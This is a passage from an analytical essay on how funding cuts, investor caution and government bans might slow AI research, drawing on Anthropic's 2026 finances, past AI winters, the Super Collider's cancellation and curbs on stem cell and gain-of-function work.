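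Anthropic's position then changed quickly. In the second quarter of 2026 it made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* reports that the company's revenue had risen by 1,368% in a year, while its compute and infrastructure costs had risen by 300%. Tom's Hardware estimates that, in the first half of the year, Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run its models for customers, or 66 cents after also subtracting marketing and payments to partners. Customers were therefore paying for most of Anthropic's research in mid-2026, but the company needs investors to fund research on the scale it plans next.

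Those plans are hard to reverse. Tom's Hardware puts the average cost of Anthropic's five largest compute deals at $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered everything, more than twice the company's annualized second-quarter revenue. In September, Anthropic expected to spend at least $518 billion over a decade. About 80% of that is spending it either cannot cancel or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) cites a higher estimate of up to $807 billion, but warns that the figure mixes firm commitments with spending that may never happen.

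A developer with contracts like these can't respond to weak demand simply by buying less. It has to grow enough to meet its commitments, renegotiate them or fail. Its failure would also hurt its suppliers. Anthropic, for example, has promised Google at least $111 billion, and Google's cloud business reports $561 billion of unfulfilled orders. If that total includes Anthropic's promise, about a fifth of it depends on one customer that has only just become profitable.

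### Why developers buy less than their forecasts justify

In the early 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic was not buying far more compute. Amodei expected AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a data center" within a few years, and Patel thought that would be worth trillions. The interview explains how financial risk restrains even a developer that believes the rewards will be enormous.

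Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year and was running at about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. Because new data centres take a year or two to build, the company had to decide then how much compute it wanted in 2027. Another two years of tenfold growth would bring revenue to $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Amodei said that if the company committed to buying $1 trillion of compute a year from then on and revenue reached only $800 billion, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. Fivefold annual growth would bring revenue to $250 billion, a quarter of the compute bill.

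A developer that buys too little compute loses some sales and may fall behind a rival, but one that buys too much may go bankrupt before its forecast comes true. Amodei therefore planned for growth somewhat below the rate he thought possible. Patel objected that a competitor might buy the trillion dollars' worth of compute. Amodei agreed that this would give the competitor some advantage, but said it might go bankrupt first.

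He also doubted that the extra research would be worth the money. In his simplified example, a company spends $100 billion a year on compute, half to serve customers and half for training. Customers pay it $150 billion, so it makes a profit of $50 billion. Moving $20 billion of compute from serving customers to training would increase training compute by a factor of only 1.4, which would bring little progress if progress depends on multiplying compute. The company might do better to serve more customers or hire better engineers.

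The whole industry will eventually meet a limit of this kind. Amodei said that its compute was growing about threefold a year, and he expects even an economy transformed by AI to grow by only 10% to 20% a year. Chip performance per dollar improves by about 49% a year, so tripling compute means roughly doubling spending. At that rate, spending of $1 trillion a year would exceed the world's current annual output in less than seven years. Compute growth therefore has to slow even if nobody loses faith in AI, unless chips become cheaper much faster or the economy grows far more than Amodei expects.

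Amodei expects spending on training to level off eventually while better methods keep improving the models. Rising expense would then slow profitable companies without causing a crash.

### How far investors will go

According to Epoch AI, the amount of new computing power sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. By autumn 2026, many investors wanted this growth to slow further.

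In November, Bank of America surveyed 169 fund managers managing a total of $461 billion. CNA's *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006* reports that a record 38% thought companies were investing too much. The survey also found that 52% expected at least one of the big AI data-centre companies to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. According to PYMNTS Intelligence, only 16% wanted companies to invest more, the smallest share since May 2020.

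Yet most of the managers had not given up on technology stocks. The share holding more of them than their benchmark still exceeded the share holding fewer by 12 percentage points, down from 37 points in October. Only 3% of managers expected a recession.

When investors sell a company's shares to each other, they lower the price at which the company can sell new ones, although the company itself loses no cash. This matters more now that Alphabet and Meta are considering selling so many new shares. Alphabet's share price fell 13% in one session after its October results, so it would have to sell about 15% more shares to raise the same amount. Microsoft reported on the same day, and its shares rose more than 5%, helped by positive free cash flow.

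Lenders have become more careful too. NDTV Profit reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta now pay a wider margin over safe interest rates on their bonds than they did in October, and that insurance against a default by Oracle or by CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, has become more expensive. The yield on CoreWeave's debt rose from 7.62% to 8.36%, which adds about $7 million a year to the cost of borrowing $1 billion. A company can manage the extra cost if its data centres are full, but it is dangerous for one that has to refinance large debts while demand is falling.

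The November sale of Anthropic's shares suggests that investors disagreed mostly about price. In early October, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. After a sharp market fall on 5 November, some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). Two weeks later, they bought at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. But the technology-heavy Nasdaq index fell 2.3% on Anthropic's first day of trading, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*.

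Companies have good reasons to keep spending on AI even while their shareholders complain. Google's cloud revenue doubled in a year and Amazon's rose by 39%. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 senior technology executives at large American companies. None planned to cut their AI budgets, and 73% expected to increase them. But the survey ran from May to July, before share prices fell in the autumn.

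Fear of losing an existing business is at least as strong a reason to keep spending. Changwon Chung of the bank Nomura calls the spending race "a game of chicken which nobody can quit", and Nomura puts the chance that it continues at 75%, according to The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*. Alphabet's results help explain why it can hardly leave AI to its competitors. Growth in its search revenue fell from 19% to 12% in two quarters, partly because people were using its chatbot-style search, where it is still working out how to place advertisements.

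Chung's argument applies best when one company considers slowing down alone. If lenders became cautious about the whole industry, every company would have to cut spending at about the same time, so none would fall far behind. A shortage of finance might therefore slow the race even though shareholder pressure on a single company could not.

### After the railways and the telecoms boom

Spending on AI data centres is very large even compared with earlier investment booms. In September 2026 Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, estimated that American spending on them would reach $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of the country's output each year. According to Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption*, the United States spent 2.24% of its output a year on railways between 1870 and 1890.

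The Standard's *AI's race to transform the world before the money runs out* reports that by October, Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of the investment was about $9 trillion, or 3.2% of output a year. He estimates that the American AI sector would need revenue of about $3.55 trillion a year by 2032 to earn a 10% return. That is nearly eighty times Anthropic's annual revenue rate in the second quarter of 2026.

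NDTV Profit reports that American investment in software and information processing, a broader measure that includes a great deal besides AI, reached 5.35% of output in September 2026. The previous record was 4.46% in December 2000, during the internet and telecoms boom.

Both earlier booms ended badly for investors. The financial panic of 1873 ruined many American railway companies, and the panic of 1893 ruined many more. But the country's railways grew from about 70,000 miles in 1873 to more than 160,000 by 1890. After the telecoms crash, the network companies Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002, but their cables survived. New owners bought capacity for a fraction of what it had cost to build, and internet traffic continued to grow.

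These examples suggest that a crash is unlikely to end AI permanently, but they are better evidence about the use of a technology than about research. The telecoms crash hurt research much more. Lucent, the equipment maker that owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented, cut its research heavily as its customers stopped buying.

AI hardware also loses its value much faster than a railway. Cottier and colleagues assumed that a chip keeps about 72% of its value each year, because newer chips are better, which leaves it worth about a fifth of its original price after five years. An investor who bought a bankrupt railway could wait ten years for traffic to recover, but the chips in a bankrupt data centre might be close to worthless by then. The building and its electricity connection would keep more of their value, and methods that researchers had already published would still work.

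A crash could come quickly. In Henderson's *Data centers are now the largest financial bet in US history*, the economist Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute predicts "pretty sharp cutbacks" if anything upsets the expected profits from AI. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that much of the debt is arranged so that a fairly small drop in demand could cause much larger losses.

### Why cheaper research would survive

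The cost of reaching the frontier is rising, but cheaper chips and better algorithms keep lowering the cost of any given level of capability.

Suppose a training run costs $400 million today, chips give 49% more performance per dollar each year, and the compute needed for the same result halves every 16 months. That halving time is the slower of the two estimates for computer vision that Erdil and Besiroglu cite. The same result would cost about $25 million after three years, or less than $8 million with a halving time of nine months. Language models may not follow either rate, but the cost would still fall substantially if progress were much slower.

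Anthropic says that users also pay about 40% less per task with Opus 5.5 than with Opus 5, because of lower prices and greater efficiency.

A funding crash would do most damage to the largest training runs, because they need an enormous number of chips at the same time and somebody has to buy those chips before knowing how good the model will be. Cottier and colleagues estimated that the hardware used to train GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised cost of the run. A team with a small experiment can rent a few hundred chips for two weeks, and after a crash the rent would probably be cheap.

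The size of the slowdown would depend on how far spending fell. If budgets for the largest training runs stayed flat, compute could still increase by about 49% a year as chips improved. At that rate, developers would need four years to achieve the fivefold increase they now achieve in one.

If training costs have been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, even a 90% cut would return budgets to their level of less than two years earlier. At the older rate of 2.4, the cut would set them back about two and a half years. Researchers would also have better chips and methods than they had then, so the cut would undo less progress than its size suggests. The greater loss would come in later years, if budgets stayed low.

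Costs are falling partly because of the AI boom. A long shortage of money would leave chipmakers with less to spend on new designs and would slow the search for better methods, as a ban on experiments would. Some discoveries may also require a scale that nobody could then afford, and a team working on small models might never find them.

If American investors withdrew, some AI research might also move to China instead of stopping. According to NDTV Profit, Jefferies finds that Chinese companies are concentrating on economical computing and practical products rather than on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. Those companies might therefore lose less from a withdrawal than American ones.

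Expense alone would stop AI research only if even a $25 million project were too expensive for every company, university and government. Many of them could afford that now, and the same money will probably buy more capability next year.

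## When governments withdraw the money

When governments paid for most AI research, they could shrink the field without forbidding anything. An agency that loses confidence usually lets a grant expire rather than cancelling it halfway through. Suppose one agency supplies 80% of a field's money through three-year grants, and a third of them end each year. If it renews none, the field's budget falls to 73% of its original level after one year, 47% after two and 20% after three. If the agency had supplied only 20% of the money, the field would still have 80% of its budget after three years.

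Doctoral students and junior researchers usually leave first, because grants pay their salaries. Professors with permanent posts stay but switch to subjects that still get funding. A new funder can replace the money within a year, but training a new researcher takes about five years, so the field takes longer to recover than its funding does.

Histories of AI call periods when governments withdraw funding "AI winters". The usual accounts of them often get the dates, sums or causes wrong, and most of these errors make the cuts look more complete than they were.

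### Machine translation after 1966

In the 1950s the US Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation (NSF) began funding research on machine translation, mainly to read Soviet science. By 1963 they had doubts and asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. The academy set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories.

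In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC judged machine translation research almost entirely as a way to get documents translated. Readers of uncorrected machine translations in physics were 21% slower than readers of human translations, and their comprehension was 29% lower. The Air Force had people correct its machine translations, which brought the cost to $36 per 1,000 Russian words, while outside contractors charged $33. The committee also found no shortage of translators. About 500 were looking for work through the government's employment office in Washington, which had no requests for full-time translators.

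The possible reward was also small. The government spent about $13 million a year on translation, so even a perfect machine that cost nothing to run could not have saved it more than that. ALPAC was puzzled that anyone would spend substantial sums to mechanise "a small and already economically depressed industry". Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, a history of the report, objects that the committee considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies when international business was growing quickly. In the funding rule, ALPAC's V was the value to one customer, and the agencies had no particular reason to pay for the much larger value to the world.

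ALPAC put the government's spending on machine translation and related subjects at $20 million over ten years, a figure that historians still repeat. Hutchins went through the committee's accounts and thinks American machine translation research received closer to $12 million or $13 million. The $20 million included the cost of ALPAC itself, a linguistics project that few people considered machine translation, and military money that seems to have gone mostly to computer equipment.

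ALPAC recommended supporting linguistics as a science, including experiments in translation, although people often remember it as having told the government to stop the funding. Pierce proposed $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics at four or five centres, which is more than machine translation had received in an average year, even by ALPAC's own figures. The academy's science policy committee had asked him for the proposal because it feared that the report, read by itself, would end support for computational linguistics too.

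Hutchins also shows that the decline began before the report and continued long after it. Projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan ended in 1962, and Harvard's in 1964. The Georgetown University project, which ALPAC criticised by name, had received no funding since 1963. But Wayne State University's project continued until 1972, and the University of Texas's until 1975. The Texas group started again in 1978 with money from the German company Siemens.

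Government agencies also kept using the systems they already had. Troike (1976) reported in *The Future of MT* that programmes such as those at Oak Ridge and Wright-Patterson Air Force Base were still producing thousands of usable translations a year, although they relied on research that was nearly twenty years old. Troike thought ALPAC's conclusion was not strictly justified but called the cut timely, because the existing projects had largely exhausted their available methods.

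Estimates of how long the gap lasted depend on whether one counts government funding or research. Hutchins writes in his history of the report that substantial American government funding stopped for some twenty years, and in *Machine Translation over Fifty Years* that American research virtually ended for more than a decade. Both can be true, since companies and foreign governments returned to the subject before the American government did. Researchers in Europe and Japan had never stopped. Peter Toma, who left the Georgetown project in 1962, later developed Systran, a translation system that the European Commission bought in the 1970s. ALPAC therefore contributed to a long slowdown in the United States and to some work moving abroad, but it did not end the research.

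### The Mansfield Amendment and DARPA

The Defense Department's ARPA was far more important to AI than the translation programme. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) describes how ARPA turned a collection of small projects into a large field after 1962 and supplied most American support for AI from the 1960s through the 1990s. The early money came with few conditions. MIT's Project MAC, a computing project, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives.

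During the Vietnam War, many members of Congress came to think that the military had too much influence over universities. Section 203 of *Public Law 91-121* (1969), a provision named after Senator Mike Mansfield, was meant to limit this influence. It barred the military from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

Section 203 applied only to money authorised by that Act, for the financial year ending in June 1970, though popular accounts treat it as a lasting ban on basic research. In October 1970, section 204 of the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 91-441* (1970) replaced the test with a much looser one, which required only "a potential relationship" to a military function, in the opinion of the Secretary of Defense. The next section of the law called for more government support of basic research, with a larger share coming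 from the NSF, a civilian agency.

The law mattered mainly because it made officials cautious. A determined official could have found a potential military use for almost anything in AI. In 1972 the agency added "Defense" to its name and became DARPA. George Heilmeier, its director from 1975 to 1977, wanted clearer military benefits from the work. The Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes his tenure as the first prominent example of directors taking a narrower view of what was useful to the armed services.

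Some of the best-known laboratories lost substantial funding. In the early 1970s, DARPA stopped paying for the Stanford Research Institute's work on Shakey, a mobile robot that could plan its own movements. DARPA also supported speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon through a five-year programme that cost about $3 million a year across several institutions. The programme ran to its planned end in 1976, although DARPA is often said to have cancelled it in disappointment in 1974. One of Carnegie Mellon's systems met the main targets, but DARPA did not fund the next stage that researchers had hoped for.

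In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh argues that the field as a whole did not shrink. He counted the members of SIGART, the AI group within the main American society of computer scientists. It had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. The whole society grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

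Membership is a poor measure of research money, because joining a society costs very little and many members only wanted to follow the subject. SIGART could have grown even if MIT or Stanford suffered severe cuts, but its growth makes it hard to believe that many people were abandoning AI. Haigh suggests that the period looks worse than it was because the few laboratories that DARPA had funded generously also produced most of the people who later wrote memoirs.

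Researchers also found other work and funders. Peter Hart, who had worked on the Stanford Research Institute's robot project, moved on to a computer program for finding mineral deposits. He then ran an AI laboratory for the oil-services company Schlumberger and co-founded his own company in 1983. The National Institutes of Health paid for a computer at Stanford that medical AI researchers around the country could share. DARPA itself continued to fund AI, though increasingly for military applications. Across the country, AI research seems to have changed direction in the 1970s, with a slowdown in the most speculative work.

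### Lighthill and British AI

Britain also had one dominant public funder of university AI research, the Science Research Council, and one leading laboratory, Donald Michie's at Edinburgh. In the early 1970s the council asked James Lighthill, an eminent applied mathematician who did not work on AI, to review the field. It published his report in 1973.

Lighthill sorted AI research into three categories. He approved of practical automation, such as machines that recognise printed characters, and of computer models that helped scientists understand the brain. He saw little value in work meant to connect the two, especially building general-purpose robots. His main technical objection was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program must consider 10 actions at each step, looking 5 steps ahead means examining 100,000 sequences, and looking 10 steps ahead means 10 billion. Methods that worked on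 toy problems might therefore fail on real ones, however fast computers became.

The objection was serious, and complexity theorists were reaching similar conclusions about many of the problems AI researchers had chosen. But according to Communications of the ACM, the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Michie's laboratory, where there had been bitter disputes over people and equipment.

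Edinburgh's robot project, whose machine could assemble a toy car from a heap of parts, lost its support, and Michie ended up with a much smaller unit. No figure for the total British cut is as well established as ALPAC's figures. AI research continued at Edinburgh, Sussex, Essex and elsewhere, so the common claim that Lighthill ended it in Britain is wrong. It is also doubtful that he caused the American cuts. American policy had begun to change with the law of 1969, and Haigh finds it unclear whether the report had any broad international effect.

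The research that survived at Edinburgh included work by Robert Kowalski and his colleagues, who helped to develop logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) chose logic programming as the basis of its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Alarmed by the Japanese project, the British government set up the Alvey programme in 1983, which combined £200 million of public money with £150 million from industry for advanced computing, including AI. Research that Britain had continued on a small budget therefore helped to bring about a large increase in its spending, about ten years after the Lighthill report.

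### Two expensive programmes of the 1980s

Fear of Japan also brought American money back. Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, describes how Edward Feigenbaum of Stanford campaigned for massive public spending on expert systems, programs that apply hundreds or thousands of rules taken from human specialists. DARPA began its Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and spent about $1 billion on it over the next ten years. The agency promised Congress direct military applications and chose a self-driving vehicle as one test case.

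In 1984 Drew McDermott of Yale warned a conference what might happen if expectations for AI became too high. In his worst case, the military vehicles would fail, the Japanese government would leave computing, and every start-up would go out of business. Researchers would be unable to get money for anything connected with AI and would hurriedly rename their projects.

DARPA gave up its autonomous vehicle project at the end of 1987, partly because the results were disappointing and partly because budgets were tighter. Its leaders let the Strategic Computing program fade away without formally cancelling it, and moved money to high-performance computers for scientific calculation. Companies lost interest at about the same time. They had bought expert systems to save on expensive specialists, but then had to hire other specialists to maintain the systems' rules. The computer maker DEC said that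 two of its systems saved more than $40 million a year, but by 1989 it needed 59 technical staff to look after its expert systems, an expense few companies could afford.

Events in Japan were less dramatic than McDermott's scenario. MITI planned the Fifth Generation project to last about ten years and completed the main programme in 1992, although people often say that Japan cancelled it. MITI spent roughly $400 million on the project and paid for a small follow-on. The researchers built working computers with hundreds of processors, but not the machines that were supposed to converse and reason like people. Few companies wanted the specialised hardware, because ordinary processors had improved so quickly. The government kept funding computing research, and in 1992 MITI began another ten-year programme, Real World Computing, which included work on neural networks, the type of program behind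 today's AI.

Haigh describes what followed as a two-decade slump and considers it the only real AI winter. It was deeper than the 1970s downturn because private customers withdrew along with the government. One of his measures, how often English-language books and other texts mention artificial intelligence, had fallen by 2010 to less than a third of its 1980s peak.

That measure exaggerates the decline because, as McDermott had anticipated, many researchers continued their work under other names, such as machine learning and pattern recognition. DARPA's speech recognition research had progressed well. Carnegie Mellon had used Strategic Computing money to develop a self-driving van, and around 1989 a doctoral student there trained a neural network to steer it. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

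Funders outside the United States also supported the work that led to the present boom. Geoffrey Hinton moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto in 1987, partly because he disliked depending on military money. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported him there, and in 2004 it began a small programme on neural networks under his leadership. In 2012 he and two of his students produced AlexNet. A modest funder with different priorities had sustained a line of research that most of the field considered unpromising. A government that wanted to halt AI research by withdrawing money would have to persuade every such funder to do the same.

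### The Superconducting Super Collider

Unlike these programmes, the Superconducting Super Collider ended mainly because it had become too expensive. American physicists planned to accelerate protons around an 87-kilometre ring under Texas and smash them together at 40 trillion electronvolts (TeV), about twenty times the energy of any collider then running.

In 1986, designers estimated that the accelerator would cost about $3 billion, not counting the detectors and some other expenses. The Department of Energy gave Congress a fuller estimate of $4.4 billion in 1987. Engineers then decided that the magnets needed a wider opening and that the protons should enter the main ring at a higher energy. These changes helped raise the estimate to more than $8 billion by 1991. In 1993, the new Clinton administration proposed building it more slowly to reduce annual spending, which raised the total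 again. By then the estimate was at least $11 billion.

The department had also counted on about $1.7 billion from other countries, mainly Japan, and received almost none of it. The Cold War had ended, and many new members of Congress had promised to reduce the deficit. In June 1993 the House of Representatives voted to keep the space station by a single vote, and the next day it voted against the collider. The Senate still supported the collider, but the House voted against it again in October, by almost two to one, and Congress cancelled the project.

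The government had spent about $2 billion and dug roughly 23 kilometres of tunnel. Congress could not recover that money, so it had to decide whether to spend another $9 billion, more than twice the 1987 estimate for the whole project. About 2,000 people at the laboratory lost their jobs, and some of the physicists left for finance or computing.

Particle physics continued after the Texas project was cancelled. Fermilab, near Chicago, discovered the top quark in 1995 with a smaller collider. CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, had already been planning the Large Hadron Collider, and its member states approved it in December 1994. The new collider was much cheaper than the Texas one, largely because CERN could put it in a 27-kilometre tunnel it had dug for an earlier machine. The United States later contributed $531 million. In 2012 physicists at CERN announced the discovery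 of the Higgs boson, one of the main things the American collider was supposed to find.

Only some of the research planned for the Texas collider could move to CERN. CERN's collider has a design energy of 14 TeV, about a third of what the Texas machine would have reached, and more than thirty years after the cancellation, nobody has built one that can reach the higher energies. High costs and the loss of one funder have brought experiments at those energies close to a halt, even though nobody has forbidden them and physicists still want to do them.

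Those experiments also had no smaller version. An AI team that is short of money can train a smaller model, but physicists who need a 40 TeV collision cannot get part of the answer from a 10 TeV one. No private investor could take over either, because nobody can own a discovery like the Higgs boson, so the captured share in the funding rule was practically zero.

### Embryonic stem cells

Research on human embryonic stem cells better shows how much a partial withdrawal of funding slows a field. James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin first isolated these cells, which can develop into almost any type of cell, in 1998. Obtaining them meant destroying embryos. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced that the federal government would fund research on embryonic stem cells only if it used cell lines that already existed. The government counted more than 60 such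 lines, but only about 20 proved usable. Scientists could still legally create and study new lines with private or state money.

Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern measured the effect in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012). Because the field was new and growing everywhere, they had to estimate how much Americans would have published without the policy. For comparison, they used RNA interference, a method of switching off genes that also had its breakthrough in 1998 but caused no similar political dispute. In each field, they separately counted the American and foreign papers that cited the founding work. If the American share fell after 2001 in stem cells but not in RNA interference, the funding policy was the likely reason.

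"Growing Stem Cells," a 2012 paper, estimates that after the United States restricted federal funding in 2001, American research on human embryonic stem cells fell 35% to 40% below the level it would otherwise have reached. Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003, and it then narrowed. Researchers at elite American universities drove the recovery, along with Americans who worked with foreign partners. They could find private money, or collaborators whose governments had no such rule, more easily than scientists at less wealthy institutions could.

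The 35% to 40% figure is the gap between American research and its expected level, so the number of papers didn't necessarily fall by that much. Because the comparison includes foreign research, some of the gap could reflect countries such as Britain and Singapore spending more to attract the field, as well as Americans doing less.

American scientists started to catch up before the largest replacement funder, California's new state agency, made its first grants in 2006. The state's voters had approved $3 billion for stem cell research in November 2004. The recovery also began years before President Barack Obama removed the main federal restriction in 2009.

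### One funder and distant returns

Withdrawing money did the most damage where one funder supplied most of it and nobody else could expect to profit soon. DARPA could reshape American AI because it reportedly spent more on the field in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined. The collider had no replacement funder in the United States. Stem cell researchers lost only part of their federal money and could turn to wealthy universities, charities and foreign partners, so they recovered within a few years.

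Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was vulnerable to changes in government funding. A handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and for decades they produced little with clear commercial potential. The first two are still true, but the third no longer is, because companies now sell AI services on a huge scale and private investors pay for the largest training runs. If the American government ended every AI research grant, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could continue their main projects with hardly any interruption.

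Universities would be hit much harder. In 1999 the National Research Council found that federal money provided the vast majority of funding for university computing research, and professors still rely heavily on it. Work with no obvious product would suffer most, including theory and unfashionable alternatives to current methods. Neural networks were once such an alternative. Some doctoral students would move to companies or abroad, and others would never enter the field. Frontier developers would notice several years later, when they had fewer trained people to hire.

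## When governments forbid or suspend research

Withdrawing a laboratory's public grant may not stop its research, because the laboratory can look for another funder. To stop the work itself, a government has to define the forbidden research, detect it, punish the people who do it, and keep other countries from hosting them.

### How a ban works

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. This means work on a germ or toxin that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, including making a germ spread more easily, infect new species or resist drugs.

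Forbidden research is harder to define than forbidden goods because nobody knows the result of an experiment beforehand. Cobb explains in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (2026) that earlier American rules relied on a limited list of regulated pathogens. Scientists could check the list quickly, but they could also avoid regulation by choosing a pathogen that wasn't on it. The new definition depends on the likely consequences of the work, which closes that gap but leaves more room for argument. According to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), even some scientists who want tighter regulation fear that the vague wording will make the rules less clear.

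Detection relies mainly on scientists reporting themselves. Applicants for federal money must state in writing whether their project falls under the definition, and their institution must certify the answer. A new review body may audit up to 25% of the negative answers each year. Scientists who find that their work may meet the definition must stop it immediately and report it within 24 hours.

Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their federal funding immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. A scientist who thinks only about money will obey if

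gain from the forbidden work < chance of detection × penalty

A laboratory that receives $1 million a year from the government would lose $5 million if it went five years without that funding. If auditors check a quarter of the negative answers and recognise every false one they check, the expected penalty for answering falsely is $1.25 million. If they recognise only one in five of the false answers they check, it is $250,000. A laboratory that has never taken federal money would lose almost nothing.

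In a footnote, the government concedes that it would need new legislation to stop privately funded work. Institutions that take federal money for the life sciences must report any such work once a year, but the government only encourages them to prevent it. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a foreign organisation or person on an official list.

Research in other countries is the hardest to restrict. The United States will not fund life sciences research in "countries of concern", and elsewhere abroad it will fund such research only if it considers the local oversight adequate. But it can't forbid a Dutch or Chinese laboratory to do the same research with its own money.

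### Recombinant DNA

Scientists, rather than a government, began the most famous suspension of research. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put this "recombinant DNA" into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to give *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents. He postponed the experiment after colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped.

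In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and the other would join bacterial DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer. The letter had no legal force, but almost all researchers seem to have complied. Only a few laboratories could do the work at the time, and most of the people running them knew each other.

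About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions matched to the estimated danger, including sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The moratorium had lasted about seven months.

In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that turned these precautions into rules and still prohibited a few kinds of experiment. Congress considered extending the rules to private laboratories but never passed a law. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, suspended the riskier experiments in the summer of 1976 and allowed them again early the next year, after a panel of residents studied the question.

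The race to make human insulin in bacteria shows how researchers coped with the guidelines. In 1977 scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a carrier molecule that the NIH had not yet certified. They later said they had destroyed the clones and repeated the work with an approved one. A Harvard team led by Walter Gilbert needed a laboratory with the strictest containment, so in 1978 it went to Porton Down, the British centre for research on biological and chemical warfare, where its experiment failed because of contamination. Genentech, a start-up, built its insulin gene from chemicals instead of taking it from human cells. The guidelines did not restrict synthetic DNA in the same way, and as a private company Genentech did not have to follow them. It announced human insulin from bacteria in September 1978, and American regulators approved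 the drug in 1982.

The moratorium did little harm to research because it was short and covered only part of the field. The guidelines lasted longer and hindered researchers more, but the NIH relaxed them from 1979 as evidence accumulated that most of the work was safe. Following them is still a condition of NIH grants, according to a comparison the NIH (2026) published when it proposed replacing them. The new policy would also cover natural disease-causing organisms, toxins and prions (misfolded proteins that cause disease). In its *Request for Comment* (2026), the NIH promised less bureaucracy for low-risk work.

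### Gain-of-function research on pathogens

Researchers studying deadly viruses had a harder time because their experiments were dangerous by design. In gain-of-function research, scientists alter a pathogen's abilities, sometimes to find out which natural mutations could start a pandemic. Two groups made the bird flu virus H5N1 able to spread through the air between ferrets, which led to a year-long moratorium on such work, as Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*. Flu researchers had agreed to the moratorium themselves in January 2012, originally for 60 days.

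The US government imposed the next moratorium on 17 October 2014, when it stopped new funding for projects that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. In *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*, the NIH attributed the decision to a series of safety incidents at government laboratories. The moratorium would last until the executive branch adopted a new policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *A Federal Pause in Potentially Risky Influenza Research*.

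The funding pause lasted 38 months. It first affected 21 projects, but the NIH exempted ten of them before it ended. In December 2017 the NIH announced in its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* that it would fund the work again under a new system of review. CIDRAP reported in *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* that some scientists planned to restart their experiments. For them the pause was only a delay, though three years is long enough that a doctoral student could have to change subjects.

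President Donald Trump ordered a much broader suspension on 5 May 2025. The NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave the government 120 days to write a new policy and paused dangerous gain-of-function research until that policy was ready. According to the University of Maine, the NIH ended support for such work in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspended the rest.

By July 2025 the NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and one of its officials had identified another 172 for possible suspension. At least 22 of the suspended awards concerned tuberculosis, according to the Treatment Action Group, which has an interest in the matter because it campaigns for research on the disease. By that count, the suspensions reached well beyond the flu and coronavirus experiments that had caused most of the public alarm. The American Society for Microbiology objected in a letter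 that month that the suspensions would hamper the development of treatments and diagnostic tests, though nobody has measured how much useful work the country has lost.

The new policy took 441 days instead of 120. In its *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the NIH called it the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research. Allen Segal of the microbiologists' society told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than prohibit research that could help detect and treat illness (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

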